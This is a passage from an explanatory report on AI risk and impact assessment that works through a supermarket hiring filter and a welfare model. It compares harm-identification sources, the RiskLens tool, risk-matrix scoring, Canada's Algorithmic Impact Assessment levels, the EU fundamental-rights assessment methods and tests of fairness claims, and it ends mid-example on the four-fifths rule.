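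For each group, the team then goes through a list of possible harms and writes each one as a sequence of events. "Bias" is too vague to act on, but a tester can work out what to measure from "The filter treats a five-year career gap as a sign of unreliability, so a woman who cared for her father never reaches a recruiter". *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every entry give at least the situation in which the harm might occur. Entries it found in developers' own documents included "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", which don't describe a situation.

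Besides harms from normal use, the team has to identify harms from misuse and failure. A branch manager might misuse old scores to decide whom to dismiss, or applicants might hide text in their CVs to raise their scores. A failure might be an update that makes the filter discard every CV with two columns.

Some effects build up across many systems. If every supermarket in a town uses the same hiring filter, a person with a low score can't get a supermarket job there, even though each chain has rejected her only once. No chain could discover this from its own records, though it could ask its supplier who else uses the filter. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in online safety, where people who sexually exploit children move between social media and private messaging, and each company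 sees only part of the abuse.

### Four sources for the list

**Ethical principles** are the most familiar source for identifying harms. Australia's set has eight: accountability, contestability, fairness, transparency and explainability, reliability and safety, privacy and security, human-centred values, and the wellbeing of people, society and the environment. Principles suit developers because they can connect several of them to tests they already run. But most of the principles describe a quality of the system, so a team can work through all eight without considering the people it affects.

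A **human rights** approach starts from the person affected. Allison-Hope and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, argue that international agreements already cover both civil rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, and social rights, such as health, education and fair working conditions. Courts and UN bodies have spent decades interpreting these agreements, so a team can look up what a right requires. Allison-Hope and colleagues base their argument on professional experience and don't compare teams that used rights with teams that used something else. Working from a list of rights can also produce abstract answers, as it did in the assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, where the consultants never used the word "refugee".

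Allison-Hope and colleagues object to lists that add social goals to rights. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to assess effects on public health and civic discourse as well as on rights. The rights to health and to vote already cover much of this, but a separate heading makes it harder for a team to skip these effects.

**Risk taxonomies** sort risks that others have already identified. The largest such collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database whose fourth version contains more than 1,700 risks (*Repository Update*, 2025). The paper behind it, *The AI risk repository* (2024), sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and by how, when and why they arise. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool for exploring the risks alongside MIT's data on incidents and governance documents.

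The main advantage of a taxonomy is breadth. When the repository first appeared, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks identified across all the frameworks. But the repository shares the gaps in the literature it draws on. For example, only 7% of its source documents discuss risks from interactions between AI systems. The number of documents that mention a risk is also a poor measure of how common or serious that risk is.

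**Records of past incidents** show harms that have already happened, usually from a specific use and to specific victims. But most of these records come from news reports, which miss slow or invisible harms. For example, a woman rejected by a hiring filter never learns that nobody read her application, so no journalist hears about it.

Rao and colleagues measured how far these sources differ. They compared the risks that developers listed in model cards on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with the MIT repository and 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. Model cards are short documents published with AI models. The table gives the share of each collection in five of their seven categories.

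| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers (MIT repository) | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and toxic content made up another 44% of the developers' entries, and technical failures and limitations made up 37%. Those two categories account for about half of recorded incidents, so developers worried about real problems, but they largely overlooked fraud. Rao and colleagues defend the researchers' interest in social harms, which take longer to appear and reach the news less often. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the developers' entries and the incidents, and it matched human labels 83% of the time in a check, so differences of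 a few points mean little.

### Searching past incidents with RiskLens

An incident database helps only if a team can find the cases that resemble its own. A search for "hiring" would turn up other hiring tools but might miss a credit-scoring system that failed for the same reason. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool for finding similar cases among 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection.

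The user describes a product, and GPT-4o labels it on eight features: technology, model class, field of application, deployment setting, scale, intended users, way of interacting and type of output. RiskLens then scores every incident against the product as σ(Σβᵢmᵢ + βₜs + b). Here mᵢ is 1 if feature i matches and 0 otherwise, s is the similarity between the product and incident descriptions, βᵢ and βₜ are the weights on mᵢ and s, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, each with an invented scenario for the new product, a first estimate of the risk and suggested safeguards.

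To set the weights, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how relevant the incident was to the product in 50,000 pairs, then trained RiskLens on 40,000 of them to predict the ratings. They compared RiskLens with a simpler search based only on similar wording, using 50 products outside the training data. GPT-4o judged which method's incident was more relevant, without being told which method had found it, and chose RiskLens's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case of ChatGPT writing convincing phishing emails, while the simpler search found one of Amazon's Alexa suggesting a dangerous challenge. On 150 products from the 20 months after the training period, RiskLens won 128 comparisons (85%).

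These results are weaker than they look because GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and RiskLens, unlike the simpler search, had learned from GPT-4o's ratings to predict its preferences. As a check, one researcher judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the answers, which matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases. This is some reassurance, although both researchers had worked on the tool. The tests also do not show whether RiskLens finds the harms that products go on to cause. A better test would take products that later appeared in incident reports, hide those reports from RiskLens, and check whether it suggested a similar harm.

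Tang and colleagues also asked 21 graduate students and researchers with some experience of AI to draft a plan for assessing a product, use RiskLens and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. The study had no control group and no independent ratings, so the improvement could have come from having a second try.

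Participants complained that the eight features described a product's users but left out other people it could harm. For a hiring filter, the users are recruiters and the people at risk are applicants. Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and retrained the model. The new model won 91% of comparisons, but this figure isn't comparable with the earlier 86% because it used new criteria drawn from the same participants' comments. The new model gives a match on vulnerable groups a weight of 0.19 and a match on deployment setting 0.84. RiskLens therefore treats two web apps as more alike than two products that endanger the same people, so its users should look beyond the top five results.

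### A hiring filter under two lists

The table lists some harms the supermarket's filter could cause, and the heading most likely to prompt a team to think of each one. The principles are Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, and the rights come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| Possible harm | Principles list | Rights list |
|---|---|---|
| Carers and people who have been ill lose out because of career gaps | Fairness | Non-discrimination |
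| The filter misreads unusual CV layouts and rejects good applicants | Reliability and safety | No clear prompt |
| A rejected applicant can't find out why or challenge the result | Transparency; contestability | Right to a remedy, if the filter has infringed another right |
| The chain and the supplier each blame the other for a wrong rejection | Accountability | No clear prompt |
| The filter marks down applicants who mention union work | No clear prompt | Right to join a trade union |
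| Applicants delete political posts because the supplier scans social media | Privacy, for the scanning itself | Privacy; freedom of expression |
| The filter favours people who accept any shift, so new staff have unpredictable hours | No clear prompt | Just and favourable conditions of work |

The principles are better for finding faults in the filter and in how the chain manages it, while the rights are better for finding harm from a filter that works as intended. For example, a team using the principles might approve a filter that favours people who will take any shift, because it could be accurate, treat men and women alike and come with a clear explanation.

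"Human-centred values" includes human rights, so the list of principles does cover every row, but one broad heading is a weak prompt. A team that writes "we respect human rights" under it has technically answered, but has probably not thought about unions.

The team could use either list and still miss fake applicants, the pay of the data labellers, and the effect of every supermarket in a town using the same filter. Incident records would probably help the team find the first problem, and a taxonomy the other two. Since most of the harm would fall on applicants, the team should begin with rights, then use the principles to look for faults, and the incident records and taxonomy to look for gaps.

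### What published tools cover

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, compared 16 tools that they had collected in November 2022. Several have changed since, including NIST's framework, which was then a draft. Eleven of the 16 stated which principles they followed, and Xia and colleagues matched these to the Australian eight:

| Principle | Tools that covered it |
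|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 11 |
| Human-centred values | 11 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Reliability and safety | 10 |
| Transparency and explainability | 10 |
| Privacy protection and security | 9 |
| Accountability | 8 |
| Contestability | 5 |

Fewer tools covered contestability than any other principle, although it matters most to someone a system has already wronged. The counts somewhat overstate coverage, because a tool can count as covering a principle with a single weak question.

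Seven tools didn't specify when in a system's life to use them. Six covered the system's whole life, and three concentrated on the early stages. One of these three, the Canadian AIA, covered planning, design and testing but not monitoring after launch. Thirteen tools were procedures built around questionnaires or checklists, and three, including NIST's, described good practice in more general terms.

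Xia and colleagues also checked whether the tools cover harm that remains after a safeguard is applied or that the safeguard itself causes. Only two tools mentioned it, both briefly. For example, if the supermarket gave rejected applicants a second chance by video, people without a good internet connection could lose out again.

Ayling and Chapman's *Putting AI ethics to work* compares 39 AI ethics tools from 2017 to 2020 with older methods such as environmental impact assessment. Sixteen of the tools were impact assessments. All 16 used a checklist or questionnaire, but only five included a process for public participation and only one included a baseline study, which records conditions before a project so that people can measure the change. Without a baseline, a supermarket that uses AI to filter job applications couldn't tell whether the filter rejects more disabled applicants than its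 recruiters used to.

Other reviewers found a similar emphasis on the technology. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of 27 AI ethics toolkits, found a mismatch between the ethical work designers imagined and the support their toolkits gave. In a summary of the study, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that most of the toolkits focused on technical work with models, even where their designers had described fairness as a social problem too.

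### What is often missing

Labour and the environment get little attention. None of the tools that Ayling and Chapman reviewed used life-cycle assessment, the usual method for adding up a product's effects from raw materials to disposal, so they left out energy and resource use. Rao and colleagues report that environmental harm and worse jobs or greater inequality each made up no more than 0.3% of the risks in developers' model cards.

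Government documents have the same gap. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, studied 684 US federal documents on AI, including laws, bills and policies. Security weaknesses came up in 332 documents, but environmental harm came up in only 38 (two in detail) and inequality or job quality in 36 (seven in detail). Hung and colleagues caution that general laws may cover some of these harms, and their study didn't include assessment forms. But an agency that based its form on these documents would find little on either subject.

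More than three quarters of the documents behind the MIT repository discuss social, economic or environmental harm, so a lack of research does not explain the gap. Questions about these harms are not hard to write either. *Impact Matters!* (2026), an audit method for AI projects, includes questions on working conditions across the AI life cycle and on the system's environmental impact.

Harm to people in the supply chain is a related gap. Ayling and Chapman use the term "voiceless" for the environment, marginalised groups, and workers such as miners, content moderators and data labellers. Only three of the 39 tools included the voiceless, either in the assessment or as an audience for its results.

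Knowledge about harm can also be lost as a model passes from one company to the next. Rao and colleagues found 64,116 model cards with a section on risks. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the standard template unfilled, and most of the rest duplicated another card. Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse its text. If the filter's supplier adapted a general language model and reused its card, the supermarket might receive a page on the risks of offensive chat and nothing on the risks to job applicants.

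Harm to a group can be hard to see in any individual case. Suppose the filter passes 20% of younger applicants to a recruiter but only 16% of equally qualified older ones. No older applicant could show that she missed an interview because of this difference, since the filter would probably have rejected her anyway. But if 5,000 older people apply, 200 fewer reach a recruiter than would at the 20% rate. A team will find this only if the form has a separate question about groups. *AI Harmonics* (2025) links such omissions to most frameworks' focus on risks to companies that provide or adopt AI, which largely overlooks the people harmed.

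Few forms leave room for deciding against the system. By the time a team describes "the system", someone has usually chosen it, and the remaining questions are about how to make it acceptable. Allison-Hope and colleagues call this a culture of "getting to yes" and want assessments to allow "getting to no" as well. They also argue that benefits to some people should not offset harm to others. They concede that when one AI company holds a product back, another may release something similar. That is a weaker excuse for deploying a harmful system, because the supermarket's applicants are better off without a harmful filter whatever its competitors do. The first question on the form could be how else the chain might cope with 50,000 applications. The chain could state the requirements more clearly so that fewer unsuitable people apply, or draw lots among those who meet them.

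### Can one form cover everything?

Arguably, no single form could include all of this, and one that tried would get worse answers, because a team with hundreds of boxes to fill will start copying and pasting. Not every harm belongs on every form, either. A supermarket doesn't need to consider whether its filter could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models assess that risk separately.

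*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly a list of questions grows. Lee and colleagues collected 382 questions from five well-known tools, including the Canadian AIA, and had 245 after merging overlapping ones and making later revisions. When they tried an early version on eight AI projects, they chose three to five questions for each of the eight principles and scheduled 90-minute interviews. That allows roughly two to four minutes a question, a pace at which all 245 would take between nine and 15 hours. Most of the questions are yes/no, so Lee and colleagues want evidence with each answer.

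Short forms can also get poor answers. Most developers who had a model card left its short risk section blank, and nobody required them to fill it in or checked whether they had. Shortening a long form would save time, but it wouldn't make an unwilling team think harder.

A better design is to ask everyone a short set of questions and add more detailed ones only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. The supermarket would answer one question on whether the filter affects anyone's working conditions, and a "yes" would lead to others on shifts, pay and unions. Lee and colleagues arrange their question bank in three levels for this purpose. Of the 16 tools in Xia and colleagues' study, only the EU's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, an online self-assessment, adjusted its questions based on earlier answers.

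In a branching tool, one careless "no" to an early question can make the team skip a whole subject. The team should therefore give a reason for each "no" and list the harms it considered and dropped. That list is often the quickest way for an outsider to judge the work. If the supermarket's team wrote "working conditions: not relevant, the filter only sorts applications", a union could see which question to reopen.

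## Scoring and ranking the risks

Organisations use scores to rank the harms of a single AI system so that they can work on the worst first. Governments also use them to sort whole systems into risk levels, with stricter checks for the riskier ones. In both cases, the ratings are mostly rough judgements, and adding or multiplying them can make them look like measurements.

### Likelihood times severity

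In the most common method, a team rates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two. The supermarket might rate the risk that its hiring filter misreads two-column CVs at 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for a score of 8. It might rate the risk that branch managers use old scores to choose whom to dismiss at 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, also for a score of 8. Many teams plot the results on a grid, called a risk matrix, with red cells for the risks to deal with first and green cells for those that can wait.

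The ratings put harms in order but don't measure how much worse one is than another. A severity of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2, so multiplying the ratings can rank risks misleadingly. Suppose a likelihood of 2 means a chance of 1–10% a year, a likelihood of 3 means 10–50%, and a severity of 3 means that the filter wrongly rejects between 100 and 1,000 people. An 11% chance of rejecting 110 people then scores 3 × 3 = 9, while a 9% chance of rejecting 900 people scores 2 × 3 = 6. The team would deal with the 11% risk first, although its expected number of wrong rejections is 12 a year, compared with 81 for the other.

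The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the best-known critique of risk matrices in 2008. He found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, according to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009), a blog post that summarises the research. An earlier post on the same blog (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when the more likely harms are milder, which is common.

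A risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose a matrix has two bands for probability and two for severity, both divided at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A harm with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 gets a "medium" rating because one of its values is in the upper band. A harm with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 gets a "low" rating. But multiplying probability by severity gives 0.09 for the "medium" harm and 0.14 for the "low" one. If probability and severity add up to 0.75 for every harm on the list, as they do for these two, every "medium" harm has a smaller product than every "low" one.

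*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such ratings with fully quantitative assessment, using real value ranges and probability distributions. This is good advice where a team can count the harm. The benefits agency knows that its model flags 4,900 honest claimants in every 100,000 claims, and should record that figure instead of "likelihood 4". But the agency has no natural unit for comparing a late payment with the fear that stops an eligible person from claiming. It needs a way to judge the severity of harms like these without false precision.

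### Scale, scope and remediability

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out three criteria for the severity of a harm. Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and remediability is how fully those people can be restored to their earlier position. ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments* traces the EU's FRIA partly to these principles.

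In the welfare case, a week's delay in payment has a wide scope, because it could affect all 4,900 honest claimants the model flags. For most of them the scale would be modest, and the agency could remedy the harm by paying the arrears. An eviction would affect far fewer people, but it is much graver, and a back payment doesn't return the family to its home. A harm can be severe on one criterion alone, so the agency shouldn't dismiss evictions just because they are few.

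The Guiding Principles also give severity more weight than multiplying it by likelihood does. Under them, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. In a five-by-five matrix, a possible death with a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 1 scores 5, so it ranks below a nuisance with a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 4, which scores 8.

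The scope of a risk is easy to underestimate when it affects a small group. If the model wrongly flags 35 of the 40 claimants who use a sign language interpreter, the error affects only 35 people out of 100,000 but nearly the whole group. The team should record both figures.

### The Canadian questionnaire

The Canadian AIA scores a system as a whole instead of ranking its harms. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (dated May 2026), describes 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add mitigation points.

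| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk points** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation points** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add the risk points to get the raw impact score.
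2. Add the mitigation points.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, deduct 15% from the raw score. Otherwise, leave the raw score as it is. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 points for the deduction.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169 and find the level.

Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%. The guide gives no rule for rounding, so a score of 85 (50.3%) falls between Levels II and III.

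The weights matter as much as the answers, and questions about data can add more points than questions about impact. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no other points would score 52, or 30.8%, and be placed in Level II. A real system of that kind would also score points elsewhere, but the example shows that the level is not a direct measure of harm to people.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a completed form, shows the same pattern. It covers a model that predicts whether recalculating an old employment insurance claim would change the benefit, so that officers can concentrate on the claims where it would. The department used an older version of the questionnaire and got a raw score of 30, which made the system Level I. Eighteen of the 30 points came from the data questions. Using several data sources and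 connecting to other IT systems added eight points. The ratings for reversibility, duration and five kinds of impact, including those on people's rights, health and finances, together added only seven.

Treasury Board officials set the weights by judging each question's relative importance, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, which is based on interviews with two of the officials. Officials have adjusted the scoring as they added questions. The weights are therefore a policy choice, and critics can reasonably propose different ones.

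### What each level requires

The level determines some of the department's duties under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The table follows the proposed wording (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024), so departments should check it against the final text.

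| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice | As Level I | Notice must also point to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Publish a general explanation of how the system works | Also give individual reasons when refusing a benefit or service or taking regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert, with the review or a summary published | As Level II | At least two experts, with the review or a summary published |
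| Gender-based Analysis Plus (effects on different population groups) | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | General training for each role | As Level I | Recurring training that includes technical aspects | As Level III |
| Human involvement | The system can decide alone, but people check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A person must review the output and make the final decision | As Level III |
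| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

The 2023 version of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no notice or training at Level I, the lowest level, and no special approval before launch at Level I or II. At every level, the directive requires all departments to consult their lawyers, test for unintended bias, monitor outcomes and offer people any available way to challenge a decision.

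The biggest change is between Levels II and III. At Level II, the benefits agency could let the model suspend a payment without anyone looking at the claim, but at Level III a person would have to make that decision.

### How one answer can change the level

Suppose the agency's welfare model has a raw score of 90, which is 53.3% of 169 and therefore Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, which earn no deduction, but a 62nd point lowers the score to 76.5, or 45.3%, and moves the model to Level II.

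In the employment insurance assessment, a process for logging each time staff overrode the system was worth one point. The same point could raise the welfare agency's score from 61 to 62, and a person would then no longer have to make the final decision. Only the 62nd point changes the level.

The deduction can lower a system's level across a wide range of scores. Systems with raw scores from about 86 to 99 drop from Level III to Level II, and those with scores from about 129 to 149 drop from Level IV to Level III. A system with 149 risk points, or 88.2%, would fall to 74.9% and need approval from a deputy head instead of the Treasury Board.

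The mitigation points need not relate to the harm either. Points for privacy safeguards and audit trails count towards a deduction from the whole risk score, including the points for lost income. An agency could get the deduction without any points for consultation, since it needs only 62 points and the other measures are worth up to 67. Departments also earn some points for things they have to do anyway. In the employment insurance assessment, the department earned two points for having a way for clients to challenge a decision.

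Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, objects that no evidence supports the 80% threshold or the 15% deduction. Any threshold for legal duties will be partly arbitrary, but Canada's also gives a department just short of 62 points a strong reason to look for one more question it can answer "yes".

The deduction is also hard to reconcile with another rule in the Treasury Board's guide, which says that once a project has a level, carrying out the measures required at that level doesn't change it. That rule makes sense, because a system that can stop a family's income remains high-impact however carefully the agency runs it. Yet safeguards that the agency reports on the questionnaire can lower the level before it is assigned.

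A department can change its level only by completing a new assessment with updated information, and the guide doesn't exclude safeguards that the old level required from the new score. The agency could introduce human overrides to meet its Level III duties, claim points for them in the next assessment and drop to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Tying the duties to the raw score and reporting mitigation separately would be safer. An outsider can calculate the level from the published raw score and check whether it matches the official one.

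### When nobody knows the answer

In its guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, as it did in an earlier version. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means departments score unknown risks as if they were absent.

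Suppose the welfare model's 90 points include four for combining several data sources and four for connecting to other IT systems, as in the employment insurance assessment. If the agency doesn't know whether its supplier's model does either, it enters the lowest-scoring answer to both questions, which is worth zero points here. The raw score falls to 82, or 48.5%, and the model moves from Level III to Level II. The agency then has lighter duties only because it knows less about the model.

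Gaps in the answers are normal at first because departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase. They must complete it again before launch to confirm that the answers match the finished system, which should correct some early underestimates of risk. But by then the team may have planned its staffing and reviews around the lower level. If a supplier refuses to share details, the same gaps could remain in the second version.

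A more careful team would calculate the score twice, once with the lowest-scoring answer to each open question and once with the highest. For the welfare model this gives a range of 82 to 90, and the team should follow the duties of the higher level until it knows the answers. Scoring every unknown at the maximum would exaggerate some risks, especially early on, but it would give the team and its supplier a reason to get the missing information.

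### Separate ratings for each right

A total score can also hide a severe harm among several minor ones. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note published by the European Commission's research directorate in May 2026, avoids totals. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero wrote it for researchers who apply for EU funding and the experts who review their projects. The note is advisory and is not official EU guidance.

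Under the note's method, researchers rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating reflects how likely and serious the harm is, how many people are at risk and how hard the damage would be to repair (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Researchers don't turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

For the welfare model, the agency might rate the risk to social security as very high, to non-discrimination as high, to an effective remedy as medium and to privacy as low. If it converted these ratings to 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average would be 2.5, between medium and high. That average would hide the very high risk to social security, and better data security could lower it further without helping a family whose payment had stopped.

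The Catalan Data Protection Authority's model follows the same approach. Its template, published by DPD en xarxa, has separate tables for the probability of harm, people's exposure to it, its gravity and the effort needed to reverse it. Further tables cover overall likelihood, severity and risk. The UN principles count the number of people affected as part of severity, while Mantelero's method counts exposure as part of likelihood.

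In October 2026 the authority turned the model into a free desktop program. A team enters details of the system, selects the rights it could affect, gives each right four ratings and records mitigation measures (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The program then recalculates the residual risk and exports a report. It runs on the user's computer without remote connections, which makes it easier to include confidential details. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

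This handles mitigation better than Canada's general deduction. If the agency promises an emergency payment within two days, it can lower the rating for lost income, but the rating for discrimination should stay the same unless the agency also reduces false flags for disabled claimants. Readers can then judge whether each measure justifies the lower rating beside it.

Even when rights are kept separate, two quite different risks can get the same "high" rating, and a team can choose "medium" because "high" would be inconvenient. Mantelero wrote the EU note and led the working group behind the Catalan model, so the endorsements aren't independent. The Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) reports that its network of data protection officers developed and tested the model, which includes four use cases. This shows that organisations can apply the model, but not that two of them would agree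 on the ratings.

### Would two teams give the same score?

Consistent scoring is one of the seven tests of maturity, but there is little direct evidence on whether AI assessments achieve it. Neither the Treasury Board's guide nor Kaye's account mentions a trial in which two teams separately scored the same system. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials Kaye interviewed, acknowledged that the quality of Canadian assessments varies. IT departments often ran the early ones, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be ill-equipped to do them.

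Research on risk ratings in other fields gives reason for doubt. Eight to Late cites a study by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood verbal descriptions very differently, even after receiving guidance on what they meant. It also cites an analysis in which the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard found that 75% of responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If a team's likelihood and severity ratings both followed that pattern and were independent, more than half of its risks would score 9, 12 or 16. Changing one rating from 3 to 4 could then move a risk past many others.

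Another team might have answered several questions in the employment insurance assessment differently. The department said its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although they were claiming benefits after losing work. It rated the effect on their finances as "little to no impact", while acknowledging that the model could wrongly classify a claim as needing no change when it deserved a higher benefit. It used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to justify its ratings for reversibility and duration, for rights, and for equality and dignity.

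Two other answers appear to contradict each other. The department added four risk points because the system would connect to other IT systems, then claimed a mitigation point for using information in a closed system with no connections to any other. The form evidently accepted both. The extra point made no difference here, but it could have at a score of 61.

A useful trial would have two teams independently score the same system from the same documents, and would compare their levels as well as their points. Scores of 60 and 80 both fall in Level II, while scores of 82 and 90 lead to different duties despite being closer together. The trial should include systems near the boundaries between levels, where disagreement matters most. It should also record which questions caused disagreement, so that the tool's owners can rewrite them or add examples.

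An ordinary team can do a smaller version of this, with two people answering the impact questions separately, comparing their reasons and keeping both sets of answers. Averaging the ratings would be a mistake, because the person with the higher rating may have noticed a harm that the other missed.

### What rough scores are good for

Even a score that measures risk poorly can be useful for sorting systems. Dawn Hall, the other official Kaye interviewed, defended Canada's scoring as a way to match the strictness of requirements to the level of risk. Without fixed levels, each department would have to decide whether its own system needed an outside review or a human decision-maker, and would have an interest in deciding that it didn't. The EU's FRIA doesn't tie requirements to risk levels in this way. If an agency rates a risk "very high" in the Catalan program, Article 27 imposes no extra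 duty because of that rating.

Points also make a judgement easier to check. Anyone with the employment insurance form can add up the 30 points, see that most of them came from data questions and argue that the weights are wrong. That is harder when a committee concludes only that a system is "acceptable". The World Privacy Forum, which published Kaye's account, warns that errors and misreadings of a score can themselves create risks, especially when the tool lacks documentation and guidance. Publishing the points for each answer reduces those risks.

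Even Cox's critique allows for rough sorting. Cox proposed a minimum standard that a matrix could meet, under which every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Assessors could use a tool that met this standard to decide which systems need a closer look, but it couldn't rank two systems in the same category or show that either was safe.

Canada could keep its automatic duties and add a safeguard from the approach that rates each right separately. A "very high" rating for any one right would put the system in at least Level III, whatever its total score. The welfare model can stop a family's income, so it would then need a human decision-maker, however many points it earned for audit trails. Some teams would avoid "very high" ratings as a result, so a reviewer should compare each rating with the harm the team described.

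## Checking the answers against tests and records

A reader can't tell from a completed risk assessment alone whether its answers are true. Anyone can write "the system is fair", but the claim has support only if it is based on a test that someone else could repeat and that could show the claim is wrong.

### What makes a claim checkable

Take the supermarket chain whose hiring filter scores 50,000 applications a year. Its team claims that the filter is fair to older applicants. To support the claim, the team needs five things:

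| What the team needs | What the chain could write |
|---|---|
| A measure | Of the applicants recruiters would want to interview, the share the filter rejects, for people over 50 and for everyone else |
| A test on suitable data | 2,000 of last year's applications, picked at random, which recruiters read without seeing the filter's scores |
| A threshold | The two shares may differ by at most three percentage points, a limit the head of recruitment set before the test |
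| A record | The filter's version, the applications, the recruiters' decisions, the date and every result, including failures |
| Someone able to repeat the test | An auditor outside the team with access to the filter and the stored applications |

The chain can't use its ordinary records for this test, because nobody read the applications that the filter rejected. The supplier may offer results from other employers, but a filter that works well on office staff could still fail on shop workers.

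The sample also has to be large enough to test the threshold, and the one in the table isn't. Suppose recruiters would interview 400 of the 2,000 applicants, 100 of them over 50, and the filter rejects about 10% of each age group. The measured difference between the groups could be wrong by seven percentage points, so the test can't show whether the filter meets a three-point limit. The chain would need about 10,000 applications to test that limit.

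An outsider should also ask to see the failed tests, because a team that tries ten measures and reports only the one its filter passes has given little evidence that the filter works.

### Unsuitable measures in official tools

A team can follow official guidance and still choose a poor measure. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools, including questionnaires, guidance and testing software. The tools came from Australia, Canada, Dubai, Ghana, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to IAPP's *The well intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised as unsuitable for such uses: the US four-fifths rule and two methods of explaining a model's output, SHAP and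 LIME.

VentureBeat reported that these tools included "faulty fixes", which slightly overstates the evidence, because a guide that mentions SHAP once counts the same as software that runs it. The six tools that mentioned SHAP or LIME make up most of the figure. The research ended in October 2023, and some of the tools may have changed since.

### A filter that passes the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from US employment guidelines of 1978. If the selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, enforcement agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allow for exceptions, since a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact and a larger one may not. In June 2023 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission described the rule as "a check" and warned against relying on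 it alone.

Programmers have since built the 80% threshold into fairness software, which people also use outside the US and for decisions unrelated to hiring. For example, Kaye says in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that Singapore's government testing software, AI Verify, at some point incorporated an IBM algorithm that draws on the rule to remove disparate impact.

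Even in hiring, a filter can pass the rule and treat one group much worse. Here are the results for two groups of 1,000 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 500 | 420 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
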